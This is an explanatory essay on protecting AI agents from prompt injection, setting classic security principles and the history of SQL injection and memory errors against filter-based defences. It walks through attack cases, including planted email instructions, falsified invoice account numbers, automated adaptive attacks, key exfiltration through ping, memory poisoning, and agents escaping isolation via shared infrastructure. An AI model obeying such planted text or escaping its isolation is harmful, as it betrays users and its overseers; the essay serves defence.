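# Principle-based and technique-by-technique defence of AI agents against evolving attacks

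## AI agents, prompt injection and two ways to defend

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as an email account, a web browser or a command line. Much of what an agent reads, such as incoming mail, web pages and shared documents, comes from outsiders. In prompt injection, an attacker plants text in this material to make the agent act for the attacker instead of the user.

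Some defenders study attacks and block each technique as it appears. Others build the agent so that certain bad outcomes cannot happen, whatever the attacker writes. The choice matters because attack techniques change quickly. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) reported that four research teams had broken AI agents in four different ways within ten days, and traced all four attacks to the same flaw.

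### How an agent acts

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines AI agents as hybrid software systems, part conventional program and part AI model. According to *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide to its Claude models, "The model never runs anything on its own." The model produces text, and the conventional program carries out any actions the text requests.

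Suppose a user tells an email assistant to pay the invoice in a supplier's latest message. The application sends the model this request and a list of tools for searching the mailbox, opening a message, sending mail and making a payment. The model replies with a tool call, a short structured text that names a tool and fills in its arguments, in this case to open the newest message from the supplier. The application's code reads the call, opens the message and adds its contents to the conversation. It then sends the whole conversation back to the model, which produces another call, this time to pay a specific amount to a specific account. The loop repeats until the model produces an answer for the user instead of another call.

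The model picks each tool and its arguments after reading what the earlier tools returned. But every action must pass through code that can block it before it takes effect.

### One stream of text

A conventional program can receive commands and documents through separate channels, but a language model has a single input, a sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words), and the application must fit everything into it. In the format OpenAI (2025) published for its gpt-oss models, each message opens with a marker and the name of a role, such as system, developer, user or tool, and closes with another marker. The application then joins the messages end to end. In the invoice example, the sequence contains the developer's rules, then the user's request, then the model's tool call, then the supplier's email.

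The role names rank instructions by priority. When instructions conflict, OpenAI's models should follow system text first, then developer text, then the user, and tool output last. The models are trained to follow this order, but no code enforces it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that a model doesn't distinguish between data and instructions and only predicts the next token from the text so far.

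Experiments suggest that the role labels are weak. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained simple classifiers to detect from a model's internal activity which role it assigns to a piece of text. When they labelled a whole conversation as user text, passages in the style of the model's own reasoning still registered as reasoning, with an average score of 85%, and as user text with a score of only 2%. The same measure predicted whether attacks would succeed. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the model confused the roles least to 70% where it confused them most.

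### One invoice, two attacks

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. In the direct form, the hostile text is in the user's own message. In the indirect form, which Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues introduced in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), the attacker takes no part in the conversation and puts the text somewhere the agent will read it. The indirect form is the main danger for agents because much of their work is reading what other people wrote.

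In the example of the user who wants an invoice paid, suppose an attacker wrote the supplier's latest message by breaking into the supplier's account or imitating it.

In **attack A**, the message contains an invoice and an instruction for the assistant to forward the user's whole mailbox to a stranger's address. The user did not ask for this. If the attack works, the assistant calls a tool that was not needed for the task.

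In **attack B**, the message contains no instruction and is an ordinary invoice except that the account number belongs to the attacker. The assistant uses the right tool to do what the user requested, but the money goes to the attacker.

Both attacks are plausible. Trent (2026), in *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox*, describes a campaign that the firm Sublime Security observed in October 2026. Fake invoices for around $88,000, addressed to financial controllers, contained instructions for email agents hidden in text too small to see and in characters that do not display. Attack B is an old fraud aimed at an AI agent instead of a person. The UK lost £41.3 million in 2025 when people paid invoices and standing payments into criminals' accounts, according to industry figures cited by Salvador (2026) in *Why invoice fraud remains a business risk as payments go digital*.

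Kim and colleagues use "indirect prompt injection" only for planted instructions and class planted data, including false payment values, as a separate kind of attack. The broader definition given at the start covers both, because in both the attacker's text makes the agent act for the attacker. *GreyZone* (2026) tests a mixed case, in which an attacker uses a note on an invoice to try to persuade a banking assistant to pay someone other than the vendor. This combines the method of attack A with the aim of attack B.

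The way the user phrased the task makes attack B possible. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) sort requests by how much they leave open. A fully specified request names the action and all its details, such as "Pay this sum to this account." "Pay the invoice" names the action but leaves the details to the document. "Do whatever this email asks" leaves even the action to the document, and Ma and colleagues found attacks much more successful against requests of this last kind. People delegate to avoid spelling things out, so telling users to be precise would remove much of the reason for having an agent.

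### What the attacker controls

Researchers mostly agree that the attacker can write text in at least one place the agent will read, but cannot alter the model, the code that runs the tools, or any defence the operator has installed. The user counts as trustworthy, although a user who pastes in a stranger's text can unknowingly introduce an attack.

They agree less about how much the attacker knows. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who knows the whole design, including the defence. The attacker in *AutoDojo* knows neither which defence is running nor what the user asked for, but can keep trying and see which attempts succeed. Assuming that the attacker can see successes is modest, because a thief who redirects payments can count the ones that arrive, even without learning how many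 attempts failed.

A static benchmark replays a fixed set of attacks written without knowledge of the defence under test. An adaptive attack is designed for that defence or repeatedly revised to get past it. Ma and colleagues automate the revision with a second language model, which receives a ranked list of earlier attempts, analyses why some did better than others, and writes a new one. The new attempt is scored and added to the list, and the cycle repeats. One filter stopped every static attack on a GPT-4o-mini agent but let through 28% of adaptive attacks.

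### How researchers score a defence

The basic measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. This rate means little alone, because an agent with no tools has a rate of zero but is useless. Researchers therefore also report utility, the share of legitimate tasks the agent completes, measured either with or without an attack under way.

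To interpret a success rate, readers need to know whether it is measured over one try or several, since an attacker with several tries will do better than an attacker with one. They also need to know what counts as success. In the *GreyZone* invoice test, the attack succeeds only if the payment goes through, not if the assistant only proposes it.

Much of the evidence on defences comes from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark with four simulated settings: an office workspace, the chat program Slack, a travel agency and a bank. It has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill stored in a text file, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. Pairing every task with every goal in the same setting gives 629 security cases. The bank, with 16 tasks and 9 goals, accounts for 144 of them. The attacker's text appears where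 an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email. After each run, fixed code checks the simulated environment to see, for example, whether the bill was paid and whether the attacker got the money. The benchmark doesn't use a language model as the judge, because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too. It measures utility without attacks, utility under attack (the task done correctly, with no harmful side effects) and the attack success rate over the security cases. In 2024 the models tested completed fewer than 66% of the tasks even without attacks.

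*Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) documents that AgentDojo's brittle utility checks can mark runs wrongly, so small differences between defences' scores deserve little weight. Debenedetti and colleagues intended other researchers to add attacks suited to each new defence, but Ma and colleagues point out that many have run only AgentDojo's built-in attacks. Used this way, AgentDojo becomes a static benchmark.

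AgentDojo states each attacker goal as an instruction to the agent, so a good score is evidence about how well a defence handles invoice attack A, but very little evidence about attack B. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, also criticise benchmarks in general because most of their tasks give the agent all the information it needs in the user's request. A defence can score well on such tasks by stopping anything the agent reads from influencing its actions, but then fail at a task like paying an invoice, where the agent has to get the details from the document.

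### From exact wording to outcome

The two strategies are the ends of a range, along which defences differ in whether they refer to a wording, a technique, a family of techniques or an outcome. For example, *SIEVE* (2025) reproduces four attacks from AgentDojo that all try to get the agent to send a certain link to Alice. The simplest is a to-do item. Another tells the agent to ignore its previous instructions, a third imitates a system message, and the last poses as an urgent note from the user, to be dealt with before the original task. These are four techniques, and each can be worded in any number of ways. They all belong to one family, instructions planted in data, and have the same outcome, which is that Alice gets the link.

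A defender can draw the line at any of these levels. For the invoice example the choices look roughly like this:

| Level | A rule against attack A | A rule against attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | Block messages containing a phrase from a known attack | Block an account number that earlier victims have reported |
| Technique | Flag text that imitates a system message | Flag notices that a supplier's bank details have changed |
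| Family | Flag any instruction addressed to the agent | Flag any payment detail that looks false |
| Outcome | Send no mail to addresses the user has not approved | Pay only accounts already on file for that supplier |

Rules about wording are the easiest to write and to evade. David C warns against filters for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", since an attacker can rephrase them endlessly. Small changes of wording do affect attacks, and sometimes weaken them. When Debenedetti and colleagues put the wrong user's name in their strongest attack, its success rate fell from 45.8% to 23.2% of security cases. A defender who collects many wordings can still have few distinct attacks. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reported that a large set of attacks from a red team, the people or programs that attack a system on its owner's behalf, may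 be one attack repeated many times.

A defence aimed at techniques covers more attacks, and one aimed at families covers more still, but both require the defender to recognise the attack by deciding in each case whether a passage is an instruction or a figure is false. A defence aimed at outcomes doesn't require this. If the code that sends mail refuses unapproved addresses, attack A fails whether the message contains a crude command or a new trick.

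Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) say in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that the general aim is to make it impossible for untrusted text, once an agent has taken it in, to trigger any action with harmful consequences. Narisetty and colleagues draw a similar distinction between in-band defences, which work on the model or the text it reads, and out-of-band defences, which control its actions from outside. But a defence's location does not always show whether it is principle-based, because a filter can run as a separate program and still depend on recognising attacks.

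Outcome rules stop only the outcomes someone thought to rule out. The ban on unapproved addresses does not stop attack B, which sends no mail. Settling the list of actions before the assistant opens the message does not stop it either. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that hostile text can still change what goes into a planned action, and here the planned action is a payment. A rule that outside text may never influence a payment would stop attack B, but it would also stop the assistant from paying any invoice whose details it had to read from the message. Checking the account number against a list of known suppliers lets the assistant pay such invoices, provided that someone maintains the list, the attacker cannot edit it, and the user has a safe way to add new suppliers.

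## What a security principle is

A list of known suppliers protects the assistant's payments only if attackers cannot edit the list and no payment can bypass it. General rules of this kind are called security principles. They limit what can happen in a system without referring to any particular attack technique. Security engineers worked them out decades before anyone built an AI agent. The best known come from military cryptography and from the shared computers of the 1970s, whose designers had to assume that some users were hostile.

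### A design the enemy may know

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published a list of rules for ciphers operated by hand. According to *Security Design Principles* (Smith, 2012), most experts remember only the rule that a cipher should not depend on keeping its design secret, because the enemy may steal it. The users still need a secret key, but they can replace a stolen key far more easily than a stolen design. Claude Shannon later shortened the rule to "The enemy knows the system."

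A filter that works only while attackers don't know which phrases it blocks fails this test. A rule that the assistant may pay only accounts on file passes, because an attacker who reads the rule still has to get an account onto the file. Narisetty and colleagues apply the same principle to testing by assuming an attacker who knows the whole defence.

### The reference monitor

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out an expert panel's plan for the US Air Force to let people with different security clearances safely share computers that held classified data. The panel worried most about malicious users with legitimate accounts who write programs to reach other people's data. An agent that has read an attacker's text is in a similar position, because it already has the user's access.

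Anderson doubted the value of finding and fixing security flaws one at a time. "Tiger teams", groups that tried to break into systems to test them, had succeeded in every case the panel knew of. A failed attempt would have proved little, because the outcome depended on the team's skill. Fixing the flaws a team found also gave no assurance that the team had found them all.

The panel proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the user behind it may do. The list can take the form of a table, with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells. Anderson set three requirements:

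- **Always invoked.** If some programs can run without the check, they become part of the security mechanism and must meet the same standards as the monitor.
- **Tamperproof.** If an attacker can alter the monitor, its decisions are worthless.
- **Small enough to verify.** Security rests on the monitor, so someone must be able to establish that it works correctly in every case.

GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time, failed all three. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but programs needed the operating system for input and output, and most of that system ran with the memory check switched off. Treating the whole operating system as the monitor would not have helped, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to verify, and testers had already broken into it several times.

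For the invoice assistant, the monitor could be a short program between the model and the payment tool that looks up each account number in the supplier list. The monitor is not always invoked if the assistant can move money another way, such as through a browser logged in to the same bank. It is not tamperproof if the assistant can edit the list.

A system's trusted computing base is the set of parts that must work correctly for the system to be secure. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) leaves the language model out of this base and treats it the way an operating system treats a user's program. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) explain that a model makes a poor monitor because, even if it refuses 99% of unauthorised requests, attackers can exploit the other 1%.

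### Eight design principles

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder described security as "a negative kind of requirement". To prove that nobody can misuse a system, its designers would have to show that they had anticipated every possible threat. No method existed for building large systems without flaws, so Saltzer and Schroeder offered eight principles, drawn from experience, that tend to make flaws fewer and less serious. The examples below apply these principles to the invoice assistant.

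| Principle | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Economy of mechanism | Keep the protection mechanism small and simple | One engineer can read the whole payment check |
| Fail-safe defaults | Refuse access unless a rule grants it | The assistant cannot pay a new account until someone approves it |
| Complete mediation | Check every access | The check also covers repeated and scheduled payments |
| Open design | Do not rely on a secret design | The operator could publish the payment rule without weakening it |
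| Separation of privilege | Require two separately held keys | Two employees must approve a large payment |
| Least privilege | Grant only the permissions the job needs | An assistant that only summarises invoices has no payment tool |
| Least common mechanism | Share as little machinery between users as possible | Two customers' assistants do not share a memory store |
| Psychological acceptability | Make protection easy to use correctly | The approval screen shows the supplier's old and new account numbers |

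The argument for fail-safe defaults is that they make mistakes easier to notice. If a system grants access only by explicit permission, a mistake usually locks out someone who should have access, and that person complains. A mistake in a list of what to refuse usually lets in someone who should be kept out, and nobody may notice. The argument for economy of mechanism also concerns mistakes that go unnoticed. People rarely try forbidden routes in normal use, so someone has to inspect the code line by line to find any that were left open.

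Least privilege limits the damage from accidents as well as attacks. It also shortens investigations, because fewer programs could have misused any given permission. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a recent incident that shows why least common mechanism is relevant. During internal evaluations at OpenAI, agents with reduced safeguards used shared infrastructure to get around their isolation, and they compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

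### Biba's integrity rules

A program with the right permissions can still do harm if it acts on bad information. Kenneth Biba's integrity model, also from the 1970s, addresses this by giving all information and every user a level of trustworthiness, or integrity. *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) states the model's two strict rules. Users may not read anything of lower integrity than their own, which protects them from contamination, and they may not write to anything of higher integrity, which stops them from contaminating others.

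Under the strict rules, an assistant acting with the user's authority could not open a stranger's email. Biba also described a "low water mark" policy, which gives any output the lowest integrity level of its inputs. Narisetty and colleagues apply this to agents. Reading untrusted text lowers the agent's level, and an agent at the lower level may not authorise an important action such as a payment. This would stop both invoice attacks, but it would also block honest invoices, as would a ban on letting outside text influence payments.

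Cohen saw the general problem that everything in such a system drifts towards the lowest level, and suggested that testing and verification should be able to raise information to a higher level again. For the assistant, the equivalent is endorsement, an authorised decision to treat a piece of untrusted data as trusted for a stated purpose. For example, the user might phone the supplier to confirm the account number. Dorothy Denning's lattice model extended such levels to more general labels for data.

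### Why new techniques leave them standing

Anderson, in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972), analysed successful attacks by programmers and found that they all depended on the attacker's program, or the operating system acting for it, using data or a program that the attacker had no authority to use. Attackers had many ways to bring this about, but a check at the point of use did not need to recognise any of them.

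The rule against mailing unapproved addresses stops attack A for the same reason, even when the technique is new. The operator still has to revise the rule when the system changes, for example when the assistant gains a tool that can post to a website. The rule therefore needs revising mostly because of changes the operator makes, which the operator can anticipate.

This stability extends only to attacks that require a forbidden action. If the assistant may pay any account, attack B involves no unauthorised action, so the monitor will allow it. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that concentrating on mechanisms that are "logically impossible to defeat" can create false confidence in the system as a whole. Anderson's design assumed that the computer had correctly identified its users and that nobody could tamper with the hardware.

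### Listing the good or the bad

*The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* (Ranum, 2005) gives a popular version of the principle of fail-safe defaults. Marcus Ranum, who built early firewalls, contrasts "default permit", which allows everything except known dangers, with "default deny", which blocks everything except what someone has approved. Early network managers often chose default permit, turning off a few risky services and letting all other traffic through. So whenever someone found a hole in another service, the managers had to try to block it before attackers used it.

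Ranum calls the habit of listing known dangers "enumerating badness" and objects to it mainly because there are so many dangers to list. A typical antivirus package of the time recognised more than 75,000 viruses, and 200 to 700 new threats appeared each month, but Ranum's own computer had only about 30 legitimate programs installed. It was easier to list those programs and refuse to run anything else. Ranum also persuaded the operators of a banking website to divert every request that did not match a list of correctly formed addresses, instead of trying to recognise attacks, and reported that the site held up well.

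The argument for default deny fails where nobody can list what should be allowed. Quest (2005, *Hacking*), in a mailing-list exchange with Ranum, described companies whose business software behaved in ways that only developers who had left long ago had understood. When such a company switched on default deny, many things broke, and it gave up. Ranum replied that default deny was better than the alternative but no "silver bullet", and would not work for a service provider.

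An agent's operator can usually list the tools the agent needs, and often the people it may write to or pay, but not all the legitimate emails it might read. Default deny therefore suits an agent's actions better than its inputs. Even a list of allowed actions can fail if one of them can do more than the list's author realised. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes such a case in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Claude Code needed human approval for many commands that could send data out, but not for `ping`, which tests whether another computer is reachable. An instruction hidden in a code file told the agent to read secret keys and put them in the address it pinged. Looking up the address sent the keys to the attacker's server.

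### Why no virus detector is perfect

Cohen gave a theoretical reason not to rely on recognising attacks. In Cohen's definition, a virus spreads by inserting copies of itself, sometimes altered ones, into other programs. The proof, under the heading *Cure of Computer Viruses*, works by contradiction:

1. Suppose that someone has written a perfect detector, which examines any program and always reports correctly whether it is a virus.
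2. An attacker can then write a program that runs the detector on itself and does the opposite of what the detector predicts.
3. If the detector reports a virus, the program infects nothing. It is therefore not a virus, and the detector was wrong.
4. If the detector reports no virus, the program infects others. It is therefore a virus, and the detector was wrong again.
5. Every detector gets at least this program wrong, so no perfect detector can exist.

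The proof rules out a detector that never misses a virus and never flags a harmless program. But "impossible doesn't mean hopeless", as Evans (2017) writes in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*. A detector could still catch every virus if it also flagged some harmless programs, or it could be right about nearly all the programs people meet in practice.

The result also does not carry over directly to prompt injection. It concerns programs on general-purpose computers, whereas most planted text is prose. A close equivalent would be an email that tells an agent with a command line to run the operator's filter on the email itself, and to forward the mailbox only if the filter finds nothing wrong. If the agent obeyed, the filter would either block an email that did no harm or pass one that did. An attacker has no obvious way to build this loop with an agent that cannot run programs, so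 arguments against filters for such agents have to rely on experiments.

According to Cohen, a virus can spread only if users share information, the information can be passed on again, and the computer can treat it as a program. Removing any one of these conditions stops the virus without any need to recognise it. Cohen's example was a system that can only display files, and an agent that can only show the user a summary is similarly limited. Cohen acknowledged that such limits make a system less useful, because people benefit from using one another's work. Cohen also saw no fundamental difference between data and programs, since information "only has meaning in its interpretation". For the same reason, a filter given only an email's text may not have enough context to tell whether it is an attack. "Send this to the accounts team" can be a normal request or an attack, depending on who wrote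 it and what the user wants.

### What a monitor can enforce

Checking actions also has theoretical limits. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies monitors that track a program step by step and halt it when it is about to break a policy. The decision to halt can depend only on what the program has done so far, not on what it will do later or would have done in other circumstances.

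Schneider treated a policy as a test on the set of all the runs a program could produce, and worked out which tests a monitor can apply:

1. A monitor sees only one run, so the policy must judge each run by itself. Write P(r) for "run r is acceptable".
2. A monitor cannot count on a later step to put things right, because the program might stop first. If P is false for a partial run, it must also be false for every continuation of that run.
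3. A monitor has to act at some point. If P(r) is false, there must be some number n such that P is already false for the first n steps of r.

A policy that meets these conditions is a safety property, a rule that some bad thing never happens and that, if broken, is broken at a definite step. Schneider's example is a ban on sending messages after reading a file. The monitor only has to track whether the program has read a file. It allows sending before the first read and halts any attempt to send afterwards.

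Ordinary access control also qualifies. A guarantee that every user will eventually get access does not, because access could still come however long a user has waited. Adding a maximum waiting time makes it a safety property, because the monitor can detect when the time has run out. Restrictions on information flow do not qualify either, because whether one value influenced another depends on what would have happened if the first had been different, and a monitor cannot determine that from a single run.

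For the invoice assistant, "pay only accounts on file" is a safety property. "No outsider's text may influence a payment" is not, because the monitor cannot observe what the assistant would have paid after reading a different email. The monitor can guarantee the same thing by enforcing a stricter rule, such as "make no payments after reading outside text", but this also blocks payment of genuine invoices. Schneider notes that a stricter policy can forbid acceptable runs, and in the extreme case forbids all of them. "Pay every genuine invoice eventually" is not a safety property either, so the monitor can prevent harmful actions but cannot ensure that the assistant does its job.

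The theorem implies that operators can run several monitors together and enforce all their policies at once, so one team can write the rule for mail and another the rule for payments. It does not show that every safety property is enforceable. Basin and colleagues (2012) refined the analysis by separating actions that a monitor can block from those it can only observe. An agent's monitor can block a payment, but it cannot enforce a rule that no hostile email arrives if it only sees emails after they arrive. The theorem also does not cover tools that analyse a program before it runs. These tools can examine several possible runs, which matters for agents that write out a plan in advance.

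### The case against principles

Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that their principles "serve best as warnings" rather than as absolute rules. A design that violates a principle deserves careful review, but the review may find that the violation is unimportant. Applying a principle also requires turning it into a mechanism, which is much of the difficulty.

Least privilege, for example, means granting only the permissions a task needs, but it doesn't include a method for working out which ones those are. Christodorescu and colleagues consider a browser agent asked to post a comment on one issue in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent only needs permission to open that issue and write in the comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the permissions have to change, but by then the agent may have read an attacker's text. Wiping its memory and starting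 again would be safe but would lose useful work. A phone app is easier to restrict because it has a fairly fixed purpose, and its developer can choose the permissions before anyone installs it.

Complete mediation does not specify where to check an agent's actions. Many browser agents act through clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about clicks cannot easily distinguish a payment from a search. Christodorescu and colleagues favour checking the messages the browser sends to the website, because these show more clearly what an action does.

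Principles can also be too flexible as explanations. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* sorts eleven real attacks on agents by the principles they violated, and classifies all eleven as failures of secure information flow. In one of them, a planted instruction entered ChatGPT's long-term memory and made it send the user's later conversations to an attacker. The paper's discussion of this attack lists least privilege among the violated principles, but its summary table does not. If experts can classify the same attack in two ways afterwards, the principle alone is unlikely to be enough to choose a design beforehand. The eleven cases are evidence that suitable mechanisms could have stopped known attacks, but they do not show how much useful work those mechanisms would also have blocked.

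Principles also conflict with one another. Complete mediation slows a system down, and Saltzer and Schroeder advised scepticism about speeding it up by remembering earlier decisions, because permissions may have changed since. Cohen showed that Biba's rules conflict with the standard military rules for secrecy, which forbid users to read information above their clearance or write to levels below it. If an organisation uses the same levels for both, information cannot move between levels at all. Smith cites a fighter-jet project of the late 1990s in which requirements to keep data separate led to dozens of cryptographic keys that someone had to manage. Asking a person to approve risky actions adds a second check, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns that people may approve a request they don't understand.

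Smith reviewed the 1975 list and judged that only a handful of its principles had lasted. Least privilege, open design and separation of privilege were still widely recognised. Companies had put features ahead of simplicity because features make money. Psychological acceptability was still an excellent goal, but few systems met it. Estimating how much work an attack would take and keeping records that reveal a break-in had become standard practice, although Saltzer and Schroeder had doubted that either was useful for computers.

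Attempts to write an official list fared worse. An international effort to agree on "Generally Accepted System Security Principles" failed in the late 1990s and again when it was revived in 2003. The US standards agency NIST produced a more specific list of 33 principles, but companies that depend on online sales have to ignore the one that says to isolate systems open to the public from those critical to the organisation. Smith suggested that such lists perhaps belong mainly in the classroom.

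Much of this criticism concerns what the market rewards and what organisations manage to do, and some of it applies less to agents. Smith called complete mediation obsolete because modern networks spread each decision across several machines. An email, for example, passes separate checks for permitted traffic, viruses and spam. If all of an agent's tool calls pass through one program, that program can check them all. Checking everything becomes much harder once the agent has a browser and a command line, which may offer several routes to the same bank account.

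## How earlier classes of software attack were reduced

Ordinary software offers decades of evidence on whether removing the conditions for an attack works better than recognising attacks. Narisetty and colleagues treat prompt injection as the latest case of an old flaw, in which one channel carries both commands and data, and sum up the history as "detection lost and structure won". Of their three main cases, SQL injection and cross-site scripting support the claim well, but memory errors support it less clearly because attackers also got round a structural defence. In spam filtering, detection has worked well enough.

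### Memory errors

Programs written in C or C++ do not automatically check that data fits in the memory reserved for it. If a programmer reserves room for 64 characters of a user's name and then copies in whatever the user sends, a longer name overwrites the adjacent memory, an error called a buffer overflow. The overwritten data may include the return address, which determines where the processor continues when the current function ends. In the classic attack, the attacker sends machine code and a new return address that points to it, so the processor runs the attacker's code. In a related error, use-after-free, a program keeps using memory after releasing it, when that memory may already hold data the attacker chose.

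Szekeres, Payer and colleagues (2013), in *SoK: Eternal War in Memory*, break such attacks into steps. The attacker makes the program use an invalid memory address, overwrites something important, supplies the location of the code to run, and gets the processor to jump there. The best-known defences leave the original error in place and block a later step:

- **Stack canaries.** The compiler places a marker value, the canary, in front of the return address, and the program checks it before the function ends. An overflow that runs on into the return address also changes the canary, so the program halts.
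- **Non-executable memory.** The processor refuses to run code from areas that hold data, so code sent by the attacker does nothing.
- **Address randomisation.** The operating system loads the parts of a program at unpredictable addresses, so the attacker does not know where to send the processor.

The 1998 paper *StackGuard* presented the canary as a technique that "virtually eliminates buffer overflow vulnerabilities". Newsham (1997) had already objected in a mailing-list post, *Re: StackGuard*, that the canary protected only the return address, so an overflow could still change a function's other data or data elsewhere in memory.

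Attackers responded to non-executable memory by pointing the return address at code the program already contained, instead of sending their own. In return-oriented programming, they chain together short fragments of existing code, each ending in a "return" instruction that leads to the next. Szekeres and colleagues concluded that no rule can stop an attack at this point, because the processor is running legitimate code. Attackers can defeat randomisation by using a memory error to read an address, then working out from it where the rest of the program is. By 2013, real attacks had shown that every protection in common use could be beaten. The Chrome browser, which had a strong reputation for security, was defeated four times in hacking contests in 2012.

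Some attacks never redirect the program. Szekeres and colleagues give the example of a program that records in a variable called `isAdmin` whether the user is an administrator. If an overflow changes the value from false to true, the program still runs its own code in the proper order but gives the attacker an administrator's powers. Invoice attack B is similar, since the attacker changes a fact the assistant relies on without adding a command.

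Non-executable memory enforces a boundary between code and data, so it does not need to recognise attacks. Both Narisetty and colleagues and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cite it as an example of successful separation. It stopped injected code, but attackers wanted control of the program and had other ways to get it. A structural defence can therefore fail in the same way as a filter if it closes one route and leaves others open.

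Memory-safe languages, such as Java, Go and Rust, prevent the invalid memory access that all these attacks begin with. *Safe Coding* (Kern, 2025) gives the example of a list in Rust, which stores its own length. Each time the program looks up an item by position, Rust's standard library compares the position with the length. If the position is too high, the program stops or reports an error instead of accessing neighbouring memory. To prevent use-after-free, Java and Go release memory only when nothing in the program can reach it, while Rust's compiler rejects code that might use memory after its release.

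Szekeres and colleagues thought it unrealistic to rewrite the billions of lines of existing C and C++. From about 2019, the engineers of Android, Google's phone operating system, instead left most of the old code alone and favoured memory-safe languages for new code. According to Kern, memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024. Vander Stoep (2025) reports in *Rust in Android* that the share fell below 20% for the first time in 2025. The number of memory-safety vulnerabilities also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025), so the drop in share was not simply due to other kinds of flaw becoming more common.

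Memory errors can still occur in the remaining C and C++ code and in "unsafe" blocks of Rust, where programmers can do things the compiler cannot check, such as controlling hardware directly. These blocks make up about 4% of Android's Rust code. In 2025 the Android team found a buffer overflow in one of them, in an image-handling library called CrabbyAVIF, before it reached a public release. Even if it had been released, the overflow would have crashed the program instead of corrupting its data, because Android's memory allocator uses an older defence that puts inaccessible areas around large blocks of memory.

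Vander Stoep estimates 0.2 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines of Rust, based on this one flaw in about 5 million lines, compared with roughly 1,000 per million lines of Android's C and C++. A single flaw is weak evidence for an exact ratio, and people have had less time to search the newer code, but the code's age alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

Practicality also affected which defences spread. Szekeres and colleagues found that many stronger protections never came into general use because they slowed programs down or did not work with existing ones. Rust saved Android's engineers work, because they had to roll back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes of similar size, and Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review.

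### SQL injection

Applications send commands to databases in a language called SQL. They often build a command from fixed text and something a user typed. The following code, adapted from an example by Kern, looks up a supplier's bank account by supplier number:

```
query = "SELECT account FROM suppliers WHERE id = " + input
db.Query(query)
```

If the user types `7`, the database returns the account of supplier 7. If the user types `7 OR 1=1`, the database treats `OR 1=1` as part of the command and returns every account, because 1 equals 1 whichever supplier it checks.

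One early defence was a blacklist, which rejects input containing suspicious words such as `OR` or `UNION`. It blocks honest users, such as a supplier called Union Foods, and attackers can often write the same condition another way. Escaping is a more careful defence that marks quotation marks in the input as ordinary text. This prevents an attacker from using one to end a quoted SQL value early and add a command. But escaping leaves `7 OR 1=1` unchanged because it contains no quotation mark. Developers also have to remember to apply the right treatment every time they build a query.

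Parameterised queries keep the user's text out of the command altogether:

```
query = "SELECT account FROM suppliers WHERE id = ?"
db.Query(query, input)
```

The question mark is a placeholder for a single value. The database handles the query in this order:

1. It receives the fixed text, including the placeholder.
2. Its parser, the component that works out the grammar of a command, identifies the action, the table and the condition. The condition compares `id` with one missing value.
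3. The application supplies the user's input separately.
4. The database uses the whole input as the missing value and runs the command.

If the input is `7 OR 1=1`, the database may find no match or report an error, but it cannot treat `OR` as part of the command, because the command is already fixed. The same is true of any other input, including input that uses a technique not yet invented. The fix is complete wherever developers use it, because it depends on the order of these steps rather than on what the attacker writes.

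A parameterised query does not check whether a value is true. If a fraudster enters a false account number through a form, the database will store it as typed, which again resembles attack B. Placeholders also stand only for values, so if an application lets users choose which column to sort by, for example, the developer has to match their choice against a fixed list of column names.

The remaining weakness is that developers can still join strings together in the old way. Google's engineers closed this gap by changing the code library through which their applications reach databases. It no longer accepts ordinary text as a query. It accepts only a special type of value, `TrustedSqlString`, and Kern gives a short argument for why such a value is safe:

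1. Text that a developer wrote directly into the program is trusted.
2. Joining two pieces of trusted text produces trusted text.
3. The library offers no other way to make a `TrustedSqlString`.
4. Every query therefore consists entirely of text chosen by developers, and users' input can enter only through placeholders.

If a developer mistakenly joins a user's input to a query, the program does not compile. Kern says that the hundreds of Google applications using this library have had no reported SQL injection vulnerability in more than a decade. A determined programmer could still get around this check by rebuilding a user's input one character at a time from trusted single letters. Kern considers this acceptable because the library protects honest developers from mistakes and does not try to stop malicious ones.

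### Cross-site scripting

Cross-site scripting, or XSS, is a similar mistake in web pages. HTML, the language of web pages, can mix ordinary text with scripts, which are small programs that the browser runs. If a site puts a visitor's comment into a page's HTML unchanged, any script in the comment runs in the browser of everyone who reads it and can act with their accounts on that site.

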